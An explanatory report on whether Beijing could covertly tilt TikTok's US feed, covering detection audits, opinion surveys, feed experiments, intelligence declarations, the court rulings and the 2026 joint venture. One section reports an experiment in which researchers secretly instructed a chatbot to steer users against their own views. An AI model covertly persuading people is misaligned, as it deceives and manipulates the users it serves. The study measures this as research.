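Researchers have some access to TikTok. Yan and Wu used its official data service to download comments, and TikTok banned none of the 68 accounts in Pecher and colleagues' audit. But the official service supplies posts and comments, not the feeds that users receive. European law requires large platforms to undergo independent audits and gives users a right to their own data. That right helped Mosnar and colleagues find the fault in their test. The United States has no equivalent federal law.

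### Which tilts outsiders could detect

Outsiders could probably detect a tilt that was large, lasted for months and affected most users. If TikTok halved the share of videos about Taiwan in users' feeds, researchers could show it with a few dozen accounts, provided they had begun recording beforehand. They could also post the same video with different captions to detect whether TikTok was promoting or suppressing certain keywords. Vorndran's claim that detection might be impossible is too strong for tilts like these.

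His argument is stronger for tilts that are small, brief or narrowly aimed. Suppose someone reduced the share of sympathetic videos by a fifth during a three-day crisis over Taiwan. At 200 videos per account per day, researchers would need at least 29 accounts running throughout to collect 17,300 videos, and several times as many accounts after correcting for the similarity of videos within each account. The crisis itself would change what people posted, so the previous week's feed would not be a fair comparison. If the tilt affected only users in one town, it would not appear in the feeds of accounts elsewhere.

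Heating is also hard to detect from outside the company. TikTok could promote 50 accurate videos made by real Americans, and each would look like an ordinary success. Researchers would have to guess how popular the videos would have been without help, which is difficult because some videos become popular for no obvious reason.

TikTok's staff could easily answer many of these questions by counting every video shown on a subject, comparing the count with the engine's predictions and looking up each promotion. Oracle's reviewers, with access to the code and the systems that ran it, might find a setting that reduced the reach of videos about Taiwan and the account that changed it. Investigators would still need ByteDance's messages, a witness or an intercepted conversation to learn whether a Chinese official had asked for the change.

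## Whether a tilted feed would change young people's opinions

A tilt in TikTok's feed would matter to US security only if it changed what people thought or did. The audits cannot show such a change because they record only what TikTok sent to test accounts, so researchers have to question real people. They have surveyed TikTok's users, but the main experiments that changed real people's feeds took place on other platforms.

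### How many young Americans get news on TikTok

Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 Americans Regularly Get News on TikTok* reports a survey of 5,166 adults in August 2026. In it, 39% of those aged 18 to 29 said they regularly got news on the app, down from 43% a year earlier, though the drop could be due to chance.

| Age | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 9% | 26% | 39% | 39% |
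| 30–49 | 2% | 10% | 19% | 25% |
| 50–64 | 1% | 4% | 9% | 11% |
| 65 and over | under 1% | 1% | 3% | 4% |

People decided for themselves what counted as news, so the figures could include anything from a reporter's video to a comedian's joke about the president. The figures also don't measure how much of a person's news came from TikTok, or how much of it was about China.

Most young adults have news sources besides TikTok. In Pew's 2025 survey, 41% of under-30s regularly got news on YouTube, 41% on Facebook and 40% on Instagram, according to Communicate's *TikTok becomes leading social news platform for American young adults, Pew says*. A user whose TikTok feed left out a story might still see it elsewhere.

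### Heavy users' views of China

The most direct evidence about opinions of China comes from Finkelstein and colleagues, some of them from the Network Contagion Research Institute. They compared search results on three platforms and surveyed 1,214 American adults. Each person reported their daily time on six platforms and rated the human rights records of ten countries from 1 to 10.

People who spent more time on TikTok gave China higher ratings. The correlation was 0.33, so time on TikTok could account for about 11% of the variation in the ratings. The correlation was weaker for every other platform, although the difference from Instagram was small enough to be due to chance.

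Young people use TikTok more and also rate China more favorably, so the researchers adjusted for age, gender, ethnicity, party and time on the other platforms. The link between TikTok use and ratings of China weakened but remained. Each step up the scale of daily TikTok use was associated with a rating 0.18 points higher, about the same as the difference between two people nine years apart in age. Heavier users were also more likely to agree that China was one of the world's most desirable travel destinations.

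There are at least three possible explanations:

- TikTok's videos improved people's opinion of China.
- People who already liked China spent more time on TikTok.
- Something else caused both. For example, a student learning Mandarin might think better of China and also find more to watch on the app.

Finkelstein and colleagues acknowledged all three, and added that more than one could be true. They questioned each person only once, so they could not tell whether the opinion or the habit came first. They also did not record which videos people had watched.

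More time on Facebook also predicted more favorable ratings of China, and the effect of each step up in time spent was about four-fifths as large as TikTok's. Facebook has no Chinese owner, so such a link can arise without one, though accounts working for the Chinese state have also posted there. The published analysis covers only the ratings of China. If heavy TikTok users also rated Iran and North Korea more favorably, they might simply have given countries higher scores in general.

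### The claim that TikTok turned young Americans against Israel

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, some members of Congress linked TikTok to young Americans' views of the attack. Mike Gallagher, chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, answered the headline question of *Why Do Young Americans Support Hamas?* (2023) with "Look at TikTok." He cited a Harvard/Harris poll in which 51% of Americans aged 18 to 24 considered the attack justified. Senator Josh Hawley cited the same figure in a letter, published in his office's *Hawley Renews Effort to Ban TikTok Following Rise in Pro-Hamas Content*, and wrote that analysts blamed anti-Israel content on TikTok for the difference between this group and older Americans.

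Axios' *On TikTok, views of pro-Palestine posts far surpass views of pro-Israel posts* (2023) reported that over two weeks in October, posts tagged #StandwithPalestine received nearly four times as many views worldwide as those tagged #StandwithIsrael. But much of the imbalance came from outside the United States. Semafor's *Asian and Middle Eastern users tilt TikTok balance toward Palestinians* gave the example of Malaysia, a country of about 33 million people, whose users posted almost four times as many videos tagged #istandwithpalestine as Americans did. TikTok is also blocked in India. TikTok called the accusations against it "unsound analysis".

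The Harvard/Harris figure describes opinion at one moment, after the attack, so it cannot show whether young people's views had changed without earlier polls for comparison. The age gap existed in 2014, well before TikTok was available in the United States. When Pew asked that year who was responsible for the fighting in Gaza, more young Americans named Israel than Hamas.

The gap had also widened before the war. In March 2023 the polling company Gallup reported that sympathy for Israel had dropped steeply among millennials, the generation born in the 1980s and early 1990s, while older generations had changed less. Among millennials, 42% sympathised more with the Palestinians and 40% with the Israelis, whereas baby boomers favoured the Israelis by 46 points, according to the Jewish Journal. TikTok cited Gallup's findings in its defence but acknowledged, according to Vice's article *TikTok*,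 that they included little data on adults under 23.

This poll is weaker evidence in TikTok's favour than the 2014 poll, because it was taken before the war but after the app launched. The Religion News Service reported that young Americans' sympathies have been moving towards the Palestinians since around 2020. The share of under-30s who regularly got news on TikTok was also rising fast in those years, so the timing is consistent with the app having affected their views.

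The ages fit Gallagher's explanation less well. Most millennials were over 30 by early 2023, and only about one in ten Americans aged 30 to 49 regularly got news on TikTok in 2022, so the app probably did not directly cause most of the change among millennials.

Opinion among the middle-aged later moved even faster. Gallup found that Americans aged 35 to 54 sympathised more with the Israelis in 2025, by 45% to 33%, but more with the Palestinians in 2026, by 46% to 28%. If a quarter of them got news on TikTok and nobody else changed their minds, about 60% of those TikTok users would have had to switch sides within a year. The war itself, which people could follow in any medium, is a more plausible main cause.

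Pew Research Center's *Americans' views of Israelis have grown increasingly negative* (2026), based on a May 2026 survey of 12,574 adults, reports that views of Palestinians had stayed fairly steady while views of Israelis worsened. This is consistent with people reacting to Israel's conduct, but videos attacking Israel could also produce the same pattern.

A December 2023 New York Times poll, quoted in The Forward's *Young Americans are turning against Israel*, found that TikTok users were more critical of the Biden administration's policies towards Israel than other people, even after adjusting for age. But as with the survey on China, people who already held these opinions may have spent more time on the app.

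The app's influence is also hard to separate from that of the events it shows. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Updating our Israel/Gaza analysis 2 Years On* examined twenty of the top pro-Palestinian videos on TikTok. Six covered or discussed recent news, such as the order to evacuate Gaza City, and four expressed grief or compassion for children in Gaza. A viewer upset by such a video might have reacted the same way to a television report.

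TikTok may have widened the gap in opinion between younger and older people, but nobody has measured by how much. Even proof that it did would not show that ByteDance or Beijing had arranged it, since users post and share videos on their own.

### Experiments that changed real feeds

An experiment avoids the problem of whether the feed or the opinions came first. Researchers assign people to different feeds at random, so the groups should start out alike, and a later difference in their opinions probably comes from the feed.

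The largest early experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Academics working with Meta, which owns both platforms, replaced some users' ranked feeds with feeds that showed the newest posts first. These users saw considerably different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes.

A newer experiment on X, formerly Twitter, suggests why that result did not settle the matter. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested switching between the ranked and chronological feeds in both directions. In the summer of 2023, the researchers assigned 4,965 American users to one feed or the other for about seven weeks. The average participant was about 50 years old.

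People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on current issues by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone in the middle of the group past about 5% of the others. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably. Their party loyalties did not change, though the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that these might take much longer than a few weeks to shift.

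People who switched the other way showed no comparable change. Gauthier and colleagues found that this was likely because the ranked feed had led some users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. The Meta experiment only switched the ranking off, so it could have missed an earlier effect that persisted. If TikTok works similarly, removing a tilt would not immediately undo its influence. But the accounts a user follows matter less on TikTok, where the For You feed mostly selects videos without relying on them.

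X's ranking raised the share of conservative posts by about a fifth, so a fairly small tilt might be enough to change opinions. But the ranking also cut posts from news organisations by 58% and added entertainment, and any of these changes could have contributed to the change in opinions. The effect seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, who were probably already more receptive to conservative posts.

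*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing a covert tilt. The study recruited 1,256 adult X users, all Democrats or Republicans, in the summer of 2024 and used a browser extension to reorder each person's feed as it loaded. For the first three of the study's ten days, the extension changed nothing. It then either pushed down posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules, or added more of them.

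Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts felt about 2.1 points warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more felt about 2.5 points colder than theirs. Either true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. Piccardi and colleagues calculated that changes of this size equal about three years of the long-term trend in American partisan hostility.

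About 74% of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience of X, which supports the concern that someone could influence users without their knowledge. However, the researchers measured feelings towards a political party only a day after the experiment and did not test whether the change lasted. Opinions about Taiwan may also respond differently from feelings towards a party.

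### Covert persuasion by a chatbot

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested hidden persuasion over a period similar to the X study's. They built an AI chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. Those who completed the final survey had an average age of 48, and 17% were under 30.

After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (regular payments to everyone). The chatbot could raise the subject only when it fitted the conversation, and at most once per conversation. Another group used an unaltered chatbot for eight weeks and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

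Eight weeks of covert arguments moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which chance could explain. A broader, three-question measure showed a small but statistically significant shift of 0.034 standard deviations. The open conversation moved support by 21 points.

The covert version failed partly because the chatbot rarely mentioned the policy. It brought up the policy in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities. Passing mentions were also less persuasive than a sustained exchange. The researchers estimated that the opinions of people who did receive the arguments moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

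The result for covert persuasion may understate what a video feed could do, because TikTok can show users videos on a subject they haven't raised. Someone who watches 200 videos a day, 2% of them about Taiwan, would see about 224 Taiwan videos in eight weeks. Participants in the chatbot experiment averaged only two or three conversations that mentioned the policy. They also rated the altered chatbot as slightly more biased than the unaltered version, whereas users might be less suspicious of videos, which come from many apparently independent people.

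The 21-point shift, however, probably overstates the effect of watching a video. Unlike a video, a chatbot can respond to each person's objections. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two experiments with 19,145 people that chatbots were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Velez and colleagues also measured the 21-point shift immediately after the conversation, before participants had time to forget the arguments or hear the other side. Neither figure can therefore serve as an estimate of TikTok's effect.

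### Whether small effects could matter

A small average effect can still involve many people. If a tilted feed changed the minds of 1% of TikTok's 170 million American users, that would be 1.7 million people, although many of them are too young to vote.

A tilted feed could also decide a close election. Pew found that 37% of adults use TikTok. If voters use it at the same rate, a state where 5 million people vote would have about 1.85 million voters on the app. Persuading 1% of them to switch from one candidate to the other would change the margin by 37,000 votes. In 2020, about 5 million people voted in Georgia, and Joe Biden won the state by fewer than 12,000 votes.

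This calculation assumes that a vote for president is as easy to change as an opinion on basic income. Velez and colleagues chose that policy because few people had firm views on it, and they expected smaller effects in a prominent election. But they acknowledged that an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election. The public usually doesn't vote directly on foreign policy, and few members of Congress would be likely to notice if support for defending Taiwan fell from 50% to 49%.

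The effect on a few people can also be larger than the average. TikTok's recommendation engine predicts what each user will respond to, so someone who controlled it could target the users who seemed easiest to persuade. None of these experiments tested such targeting.

Another reply is that a feed may influence people most through what it leaves out. A user who has never heard of the mass detention of Uyghurs cannot form an opinion about it, and would not know anything was missing. Piccardi and colleagues' results give this argument some support, because removing posts changed people's feelings about as much as adding them did. But the extension removed an average of 85 posts per person per day, far more than a subtle tilt would.

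In the 2023 X experiment, users who switched to the ranked feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. A feed may therefore influence which subjects people care about, as well as their opinions on them. But to hide a subject completely, someone would also have to keep it out of users' other news sources.

### Years of exposure from adolescence

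No study has tested the effect of watching a tilted feed for years, starting as a teenager, which is what most worries TikTok's critics. The experiments on X and the chatbot used adults, and the longest exposure was about eight weeks. Someone who uses TikTok from age 13 to 18 is exposed for more than thirty times as long.

The effect could be larger than in the experiments. A 13-year-old may have no opinion about Taiwan, so the first videos she sees on the subject would have little to compete with. Small changes might also build up, for example if early recommendations led her to watch more of the same.

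The effect could also be smaller, because opinions formed from short videos may fade or change when a young viewer learns about the subject at school. In the chatbot experiment, weekly surveys gave no clear evidence that the effect grew over time, and participants who were likely to receive more of the arguments were no more persuaded. But those participants received only a few arguments each, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of watching thousands of videos.

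Researchers could not ethically show children political propaganda for five years to measure the effect on their opinions. They could instead follow a large group of teenagers, collect their TikTok viewing histories with permission, and ask about their opinions every few months. This would show whether changes in viewing came before changes in opinion, although the teenagers' own viewing choices would still influence their feeds.

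## The intelligence case and how the courts judged it

The best evidence that Beijing had manipulated Americans' feeds or taken their data would probably come from US intelligence agencies, which can intercept messages and recruit informants. Casey Blackburn, an assistant director of national intelligence, and Kevin Vorndran, who ran the FBI's counterintelligence division, gave the agencies' views in July 2024 in sworn declarations defending the divestiture law. Both declarations are in the Supreme Court record, though the government blacked out the classified passages.

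Blackburn and Vorndran worded their claims cautiously. Blackburn called ByteDance and TikTok a "potential threat" because China "may coerce" them to manipulate what Americans see or to hand over Americans' data. Vorndran wrote that the companies "could facilitate" Chinese access to the data.

### China's record of taking data

Blackburn's most solid evidence was about China's conduct outside TikTok. He wrote that Chinese intelligence services stole financial data on over 147 million Americans from a credit-reporting agency, and were "almost certainly" behind the theft of health data on nearly 80 million from an insurer. Hackers associated with the Chinese state also took large amounts of data on government staff from the Office of Personnel Management. China had also sought Americans' health and genetic data legally, such as by investing in US firms that handle it.

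These cases are good evidence that Beijing would want TikTok's data, which it could combine with the stolen personnel and credit records.

But the thefts also show that China could obtain Americans' data without ByteDance. TikTok argued in court that China was unlikely to demand the company's data because China had "more effective and efficient means" of getting information. The argument is reasonable for credit histories and medical records, which hackers can copy in one theft. It is weaker for location and viewing habits, because a stolen copy soon goes out of date, while an app collects new records every day.

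### Companies as cover

Vorndran used the term "hybrid commercial threat" for a business whose legitimate work can also give a foreign government access to data, infrastructure or technology. The business might operate normally for years before Beijing "co-opts" it.

He thought the law gave China an advantage. Beijing can pressure a Chinese parent company to make its American subsidiary cooperate, while US law generally gives that subsidiary the same strong protections as any American company.

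He gave three examples of ordinary TikTok functions that China could exploit: the recommendation algorithm, location data and the contact list, which TikTok asks to read so that it can suggest accounts to follow. A contact list can include job titles, photographs and notes, and it covers people who have never used TikTok. If an American saved a friend's number with the note "works at the embassy", the app could read the note.

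TikTok replied that users had to opt in and that it anonymised their contacts. Vorndran described what the app could read once a user agreed, but not what it sent to ByteDance, so his example supports only the claim that access was possible. His public example of actual misuse was ByteDance's tracking of journalists. He dated the Forbes report on it to October 2020, but he probably meant 2022.

Blackburn described a case at a videoconferencing company that is closer to what officials feared from TikTok. Chinese officials had conspired with one of its employees to disrupt online meetings at which dissidents in the United States commemorated the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Beijing evidently did not need to control the whole company to interfere with Americans' speech. But people would notice a disrupted meeting more easily than a manipulated feed.

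### Censorship outside China

Blackburn's most serious allegation was that ByteDance and TikTok's companies outside the United States "have taken action in response to PRC demands to censor content outside of China". If true, this establishes the fourth level of claim for feeds in other countries, because the company acted on the Chinese state's orders. It would also be better evidence of how ByteDance might respond to an order about Americans than its obedience inside China, where it had little choice.

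The public cannot check the allegation. It appears in a group of seven paragraphs about ByteDance's history of censorship at China's direction, but only two sentences of that group are public. One makes the allegation and the other repeats it in more general terms. The redactions prevent a reader from learning:

- which countries were involved, and when
- what the companies removed or demoted, and how much of it
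- whether China gave a formal order or an informal hint
- whether the agencies learned of it from an intercepted message, an informant or some other source

These details could greatly affect how much the evidence matters. If ByteDance removed one video in 2018 because Chinese police said it showed a fugitive, that would reveal little about how it would treat American politics. The government's prediction about the United States would be much more convincing if the company had buried posts about Hong Kong across Europe in 2023.

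Blackburn's term "ByteDance" included the company's role as operator of Douyin, its Chinese app, so some of the incidents may have concerned Douyin. But he also named TikTok's companies abroad, which implies that at least some of the censorship was on TikTok.

The last nine numbered paragraphs of his declaration are almost entirely redacted. In the only readable passage, he writes that former employees told Western news outlets in 2024 that TikTok staff shared Americans' data on systems in China, and that TikTok's US operation "approved sending U.S. data to China several times". This passage summarizes press reports, not intelligence. The redacted passages could contain much stronger evidence or only more background.

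### The government's concession and its two readings

On covert manipulation of the American app, Blackburn wrote that "we have no information that the PRC has done so". The D.C. Circuit judges described this as an acknowledgment that the government had no specific intelligence that China had coerced, or was then coercing, TikTok into manipulating content in the United States.

The concession did not cover data. Blackburn wrote that China might force the companies to hand over Americans' data, but he did not state in the public text whether it had. He came close to a second concession when he described China's harmful activities in the United States, including both influence campaigns and data theft, as "not reliant on ByteDance and TikTok to date". But he may have meant only the activities he had cited, and he might describe others in the redacted passages.

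The appeals judges said the lack of evidence of manipulation could mean either that China had not done it in the United States or that the government had been unable to detect it.

The lack of evidence matters more if the agencies would have been likely to detect an order from Beijing. Suppose an analyst initially estimates a 20% chance that Beijing has told ByteDance to manipulate Americans' feeds. If the agencies would detect such an order half the time, finding nothing should lower the estimate to about 11%. If they would detect it only one time in twenty, the estimate should fall only to about 19%.

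Blackburn's allegation about other countries somewhat supports the first explanation. If the agencies learned of Chinese censorship demands elsewhere, they could see at least some of ByteDance's dealings with the state, and an order about Americans might have gone through the same offices in Beijing. But they may have learned of those demands by luck, and the FBI thought covert manipulation would be very hard to detect. The lack of evidence therefore makes past manipulation somewhat less likely, but does not rule it out.

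### What the divestiture law required

Congress acted without waiting for proof that China had used TikTok against Americans. Officials briefed members several times in early 2024, and more than 100 members of the House attended a classified session on 12 March. The House passed the measure 352 to 65 the next day. The Senate approved it 79 to 18 on 23 April as part of a larger spending package, and President Biden signed it the following day. The new statute meant that the government no longer depended on the emergency powers that two judges had found too narrow for Trump's 2020 ban.

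The law prohibits companies from distributing, maintaining or updating apps controlled by a foreign adversary, and it names TikTok as one. It applies to businesses such as app stores and hosting companies, not to users. The ban on TikTok was due to start on 19 January 2025, 270 days after the law was enacted, though the president could delay it by up to 90 days if a sale was making progress.

ByteDance could prevent the ban, or end it later, through a "qualified divestiture". The president had to determine that no foreign adversary would control the app after the sale. The US business also had to end its operating relationship with any former affiliates controlled by a foreign adversary, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm and agreements to share data. The law lets the president designate other apps controlled from China or three other countries, after a public process.

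### Why the appeals court accepted both grounds

TikTok, ByteDance and several groups of users challenged the law under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The D.C. Circuit rejected their case on 6 December 2024.

US courts apply their most demanding test, strict scrutiny, to most laws that restrict speech because of its content. To pass, a law must serve a compelling government interest, and there must be no less restrictive measure that would work about as well. Judge Ginsburg, writing for two of the three judges, assumed without deciding that the test applied and found that the law passed it.

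To show that a sale was impractical, TikTok's witnesses had sworn that it was "highly integrated with ByteDance". Ginsburg used this evidence against TikTok, because it also supported the government's fear that ByteDance could obtain TikTok's data. He noted that TikTok did not deny collecting a great deal of information, and wrote that the government did not have to wait for the risk to materialise.

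On manipulation, he distinguished open propaganda, which the law did not restrict, from secret control of the feed. The First Amendment would prevent the US government from controlling a platform this way, so he thought that stopping a foreign government from doing it served the amendment's purpose. He rejected warning labels and government replies as alternatives because neither would remedy manipulation that nobody could see.

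Ginsburg answered the lack of evidence in the United States by pointing to the alleged censorship abroad. He also found it "striking" that TikTok "never squarely denies" having manipulated content on China's orders. His point is fair, but the missing denial is only weak evidence against TikTok. The company had flatly denied giving user data to the Chinese government and could have denied this just as clearly. However, its lawyers could not see the incidents Blackburn described, and a sworn denial covering every country and employee would have been risky.

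Chief Judge Srinivasan agreed with the result but would have applied a less demanding test, partly because the United States had long restricted foreign control of communications. In 1912 Congress limited radio licences to American citizens and companies. In the 1930s the Navy warned that foreign-controlled stations could be used for espionage and "subversive propaganda", almost the same dangers that officials later saw in TikTok. This history is a good legal argument for regulating ownership before harm occurs, but it is not evidence about ByteDance.

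### Why the Supreme Court relied on data alone

The U.S. Supreme Court heard *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* on 10 January 2025 and upheld the law a week later, two days before the ban was due to start. All nine justices agreed on the result. The decision rests on narrower reasoning than the appeals court's.

| | D.C. Circuit | Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|
| Test applied | Strict scrutiny, which the majority assumed was necessary | Intermediate scrutiny |
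| Protecting Americans' data | Accepted as a justification | Accepted as a justification |
| Preventing covert manipulation | Accepted as a justification | Left undecided |
| Classified evidence | Not used | Not used |

Under intermediate scrutiny, the government needs an important reason unrelated to suppressing speech, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The justices applied this test because preventing China from getting users' data has nothing to do with what people say on TikTok.

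The Supreme Court did not require proof that China had obtained US users' data. It wrote that "even if China has not yet leveraged its relationship" with ByteDance to get the data, TikTok had given no basis for finding the government's prediction that it might do so unreasonable. That wording leaves open whether China had already done so.

TikTok argued that the government's other aim, preventing manipulation, made the law a restriction on content, and that Congress would not have passed it to protect data alone. The justices disagreed, noting that the House committee's report had focused on data and that no legislator appeared to have disputed the risk.

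The law's ban on cooperation over the algorithm is harder to explain this way, because it seems aimed at the feed. The justices replied that ByteDance used Americans' data to train the algorithm and, according to the government, had refused to stop sending the data to China for training. TikTok's expert, Christopher Simkins, had said the rejected agreement would not have allowed this for protected data, but the justices did not discuss the conflict. They found it enough that the government's judgment rested on reasonable findings and substantial evidence.

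### What Sotomayor and Gorsuch added

The other justices assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied to the law at all. Justice Sotomayor thought earlier cases left no doubt that it did. TikTok expresses itself by selecting and arranging videos, she wrote, and creators have a right to work with the publisher they prefer. She disputed the legal reasoning but not the evidence about China, and she still agreed that the law was constitutional.

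Justice Gorsuch was glad that the other justices had not endorsed the government's argument about manipulation. "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion,'" he wrote. Newspapers, for example, do not explain every decision about which stories to run. He added that Americans may even wish to work with a foreign adversary in deciding what to say, and that the usual remedy for bad ideas is better ideas.

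This is a serious objection to the government's term, which could describe much ordinary editing. It is less convincing for the case officials feared, because readers who know a newspaper's owner can allow for its bias, but TikTok users could not allow for an order from Beijing that they didn't know about.

Gorsuch also had "serious reservations" about treating the law as content-neutral, but he called his views tentative because the justices had only two weeks to consider the case. He accepted that keeping Americans' data from China was a compelling aim, citing Vorndran's statement that TikTok could read everything in a user's contact list.

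### Whether an informed prediction is enough

Both courts relied on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on material support for foreign terrorist groups in 2010. The justices reasoned that evidence about national security is often hard to obtain and that judges are less able than officials to assess it. They concluded that courts should respect the government's "informed judgment" about future threats, but not its view of what the First Amendment means.

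Acting before there is proof has practical advantages when the threat is to data, because a later sale of TikTok would not recover any Americans' records that Beijing had already copied. The argument is weaker for feed manipulation, which a new owner could at least stop.

TikTok called the government's fears speculative. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, two free-speech groups, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, filed briefs urging the justices to strike down the law. The internet law scholar Eric Goldman, who objected to the result, pointed out in *Supreme Court Upholds TikTok Ban, and Domestic and Foreign Censors Rejoice* (2025) that the unusual review process Congress wrote into the law compressed the normal timetable.

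That process left little opportunity to test the evidence. The case began in the appeals court, without a trial, and the judges relied on written declarations. TikTok's lawyers never questioned Blackburn or Vorndran before a jury or a trial judge.

The government's reasoning was also hard to refute. Officials would have treated evidence of Chinese coercion as proof of danger, but could explain its absence by saying the coercion was secret, so TikTok could not have disproved the claim by behaving well. The same reasoning would not apply to every foreign company, because it depended on ByteDance's ties to China and on China's record of taking data. The appeals judges noted that TikTok had not identified a comparable platform with equivalent ties.

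The complaint about secret evidence is partly right. The government gave both courts classified material that TikTok's lawyers could not see, but both courts wrote that they had decided the case without it. Justice Gorsuch approved of that decision because he thought people should normally be able to see and rebut the evidence against them.

The appeals judges relied on Blackburn's public statement about censorship outside China, even though the facts behind it are secret. TikTok could read his conclusion but could not challenge the incidents he based it on. The Supreme Court largely avoided this problem by setting aside the question of manipulation. Members of Congress, in contrast, had heard classified evidence before they voted.

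Even some of the public evidence was second-hand. Ginsburg cited a "recent disclosure by former TikTok employees" that staff had shared Americans' data on systems in China. The disclosure matches Blackburn's summary of what former employees had told the press. The judges did not hear from those employees directly, though other evidence supports the claim.

### What the courts settled as fact

The judges asked whether Congress could reasonably fear what China might do through TikTok, and did not have to decide what China had already done. Ginsburg wrote that the result would be the same even if he resolved every supposed factual dispute about the rejected agreement in TikTok's favour.

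The rulings therefore support the claim that China could obtain Americans' data through ByteDance. Neither court found that China had done so or had directed anyone to manipulate Americans' feeds, but neither court ruled out either possibility.

Ginsburg repeated a House committee's list of press reports, including allegations that staff in China had accessed Americans' data and that ByteDance employees had tracked particular people. One report alleged that Chinese agents had inspected "TikTok's internal platform". This would support the fourth level of claim if the agents saw Americans' data there, but Ginsburg gave no details of the inspection. He wrote that the outcome of the case did not depend on these reports.

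The alleged censorship abroad mattered more in his reasoning. He did not examine the underlying incidents, although he wrote that the government was "aware" of the censorship, which can make it sound like an established fact. The public evidence for the incidents is still Blackburn's sworn summary.

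## What the 2026 joint venture separated from ByteDance

The ban that the Supreme Court upheld took effect on 19 January 2025, but the government never enforced it. TikTok shut down its US service the day before and restored it after Trump, then president-elect, promised more time. Trump suspended enforcement in five orders, although Congress had allowed only one extension of up to 90 days. In the last order, on 25 September 2025, he approved the outline of a sale. On 22 January 2026 a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC, announced that the deal was complete.

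In March 2023, officials told ByteDance that they wanted a trusted buyer and that TikTok's source code and algorithm development had to leave China. It is much easier to check whether the 2026 deal met the first demand than the second.

### Who owns and runs the new company

ByteDance keeps 19.9% of the joint venture. Oracle, Silver Lake (a private equity firm) and MGX (an investment firm backed by the United Arab Emirates' sovereign wealth fund) hold 15% each. The remaining 35.1% belongs to smaller investors, including Michael Dell's family office and affiliates of Susquehanna and General Atlantic. Susquehanna and General Atlantic already had large stakes in ByteDance, so they profit when either ByteDance or the joint venture does well.

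The 19.9% figure reflects the divestiture law, which treats a company as foreign-controlled if owners from an adversary country hold 20% or more. Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026) pointed out that ByteDance is still the largest single shareholder.

Fortune (2025) reported that the White House had promised Americans control of six of the seven board seats. The seventh director is Shou Chew, who still runs ByteDance's TikTok business outside the United States. He cannot outvote the others, but he can take part in decisions about budgets, strategy and senior staff. The other directors come from Oracle, Silver Lake, MGX, Susquehanna, the investment firm TPG and the technology company DXC. Adam Presser, who defended TikTok's safeguards under ByteDance in his 2024 declaration, became the joint venture's chief executive.

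### Which functions moved

The deal divided TikTok's American business between two owners.

| Function | Who has it now |
|---|---|
| Storing and protecting US user data | The joint venture, in Oracle's cloud |
| Content moderation | The joint venture |
| Recommendation engine | The joint venture operates and retrains it under a licence from ByteDance |
| Advertising, marketing and e-commerce | ByteDance's own US companies |
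| Connecting the US app with TikTok elsewhere | ByteDance's own US companies |

According to Caixin Global (2025), the commercial functions that ByteDance kept produce most of TikTok's revenue. Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok splits US workforce as ByteDance retains control of key operations (report)* said that some American employees learned before the deal closed that they would work for a ByteDance company called TT Commerce & Global Services.

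This division makes it harder to separate the data. To sell advertising, ByteDance's staff need to know how many people saw an advertisement, what kind of people they were and whether they bought anything. The joint venture holds those records. Even if it sent only totals, ByteDance would still regularly receive some information about Americans.

### What retraining would and would not remove

The White House said in September 2025 that American companies would control TikTok's algorithm. Vice President JD Vance later said the joint venture would "have control over how the algorithm pushes content to users", according to *TikTok deal is done; Trump wants praise while users fear MAGA tweaks*. Both statements are about operating the algorithm, which ByteDance still owns and licenses to the joint venture. The joint venture announced that it would "retrain, test, and update" the algorithm on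 US user data.

A recommendation engine consists of code written by programmers and models trained on data. To retrain a model, engineers use software that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit records of what users watched, skipped and shared. Retraining does not change the code around the model, which somebody would have to edit separately.

Suppose a ByteDance engineer had added a rule that halves the score of any video with "Taiwan" in its caption. The old model estimates a 60% chance that a user will finish one of these videos. If the engine scored videos on that chance alone, the video would score 60 and the rule would cut that to 30. After retraining, the model might estimate 62%, and the rule would cut the score to 31. The tilt would remain after retraining unless someone found the rule and removed it.

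Retraining would work better against corrupted training data. If someone had deleted examples of Americans enjoying Taiwan videos, a new model trained on complete records could correct the error. But engineers often save time by starting from the old model, so some of its bias could survive. The records might also be skewed, because if the old feed rarely showed videos about Taiwan, few people would have been recorded watching them.

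Retraining the models may protect Americans' data more than it protects the feed. If the joint venture trains them inside Oracle's cloud, ByteDance no longer needs to send that data to China to train them.

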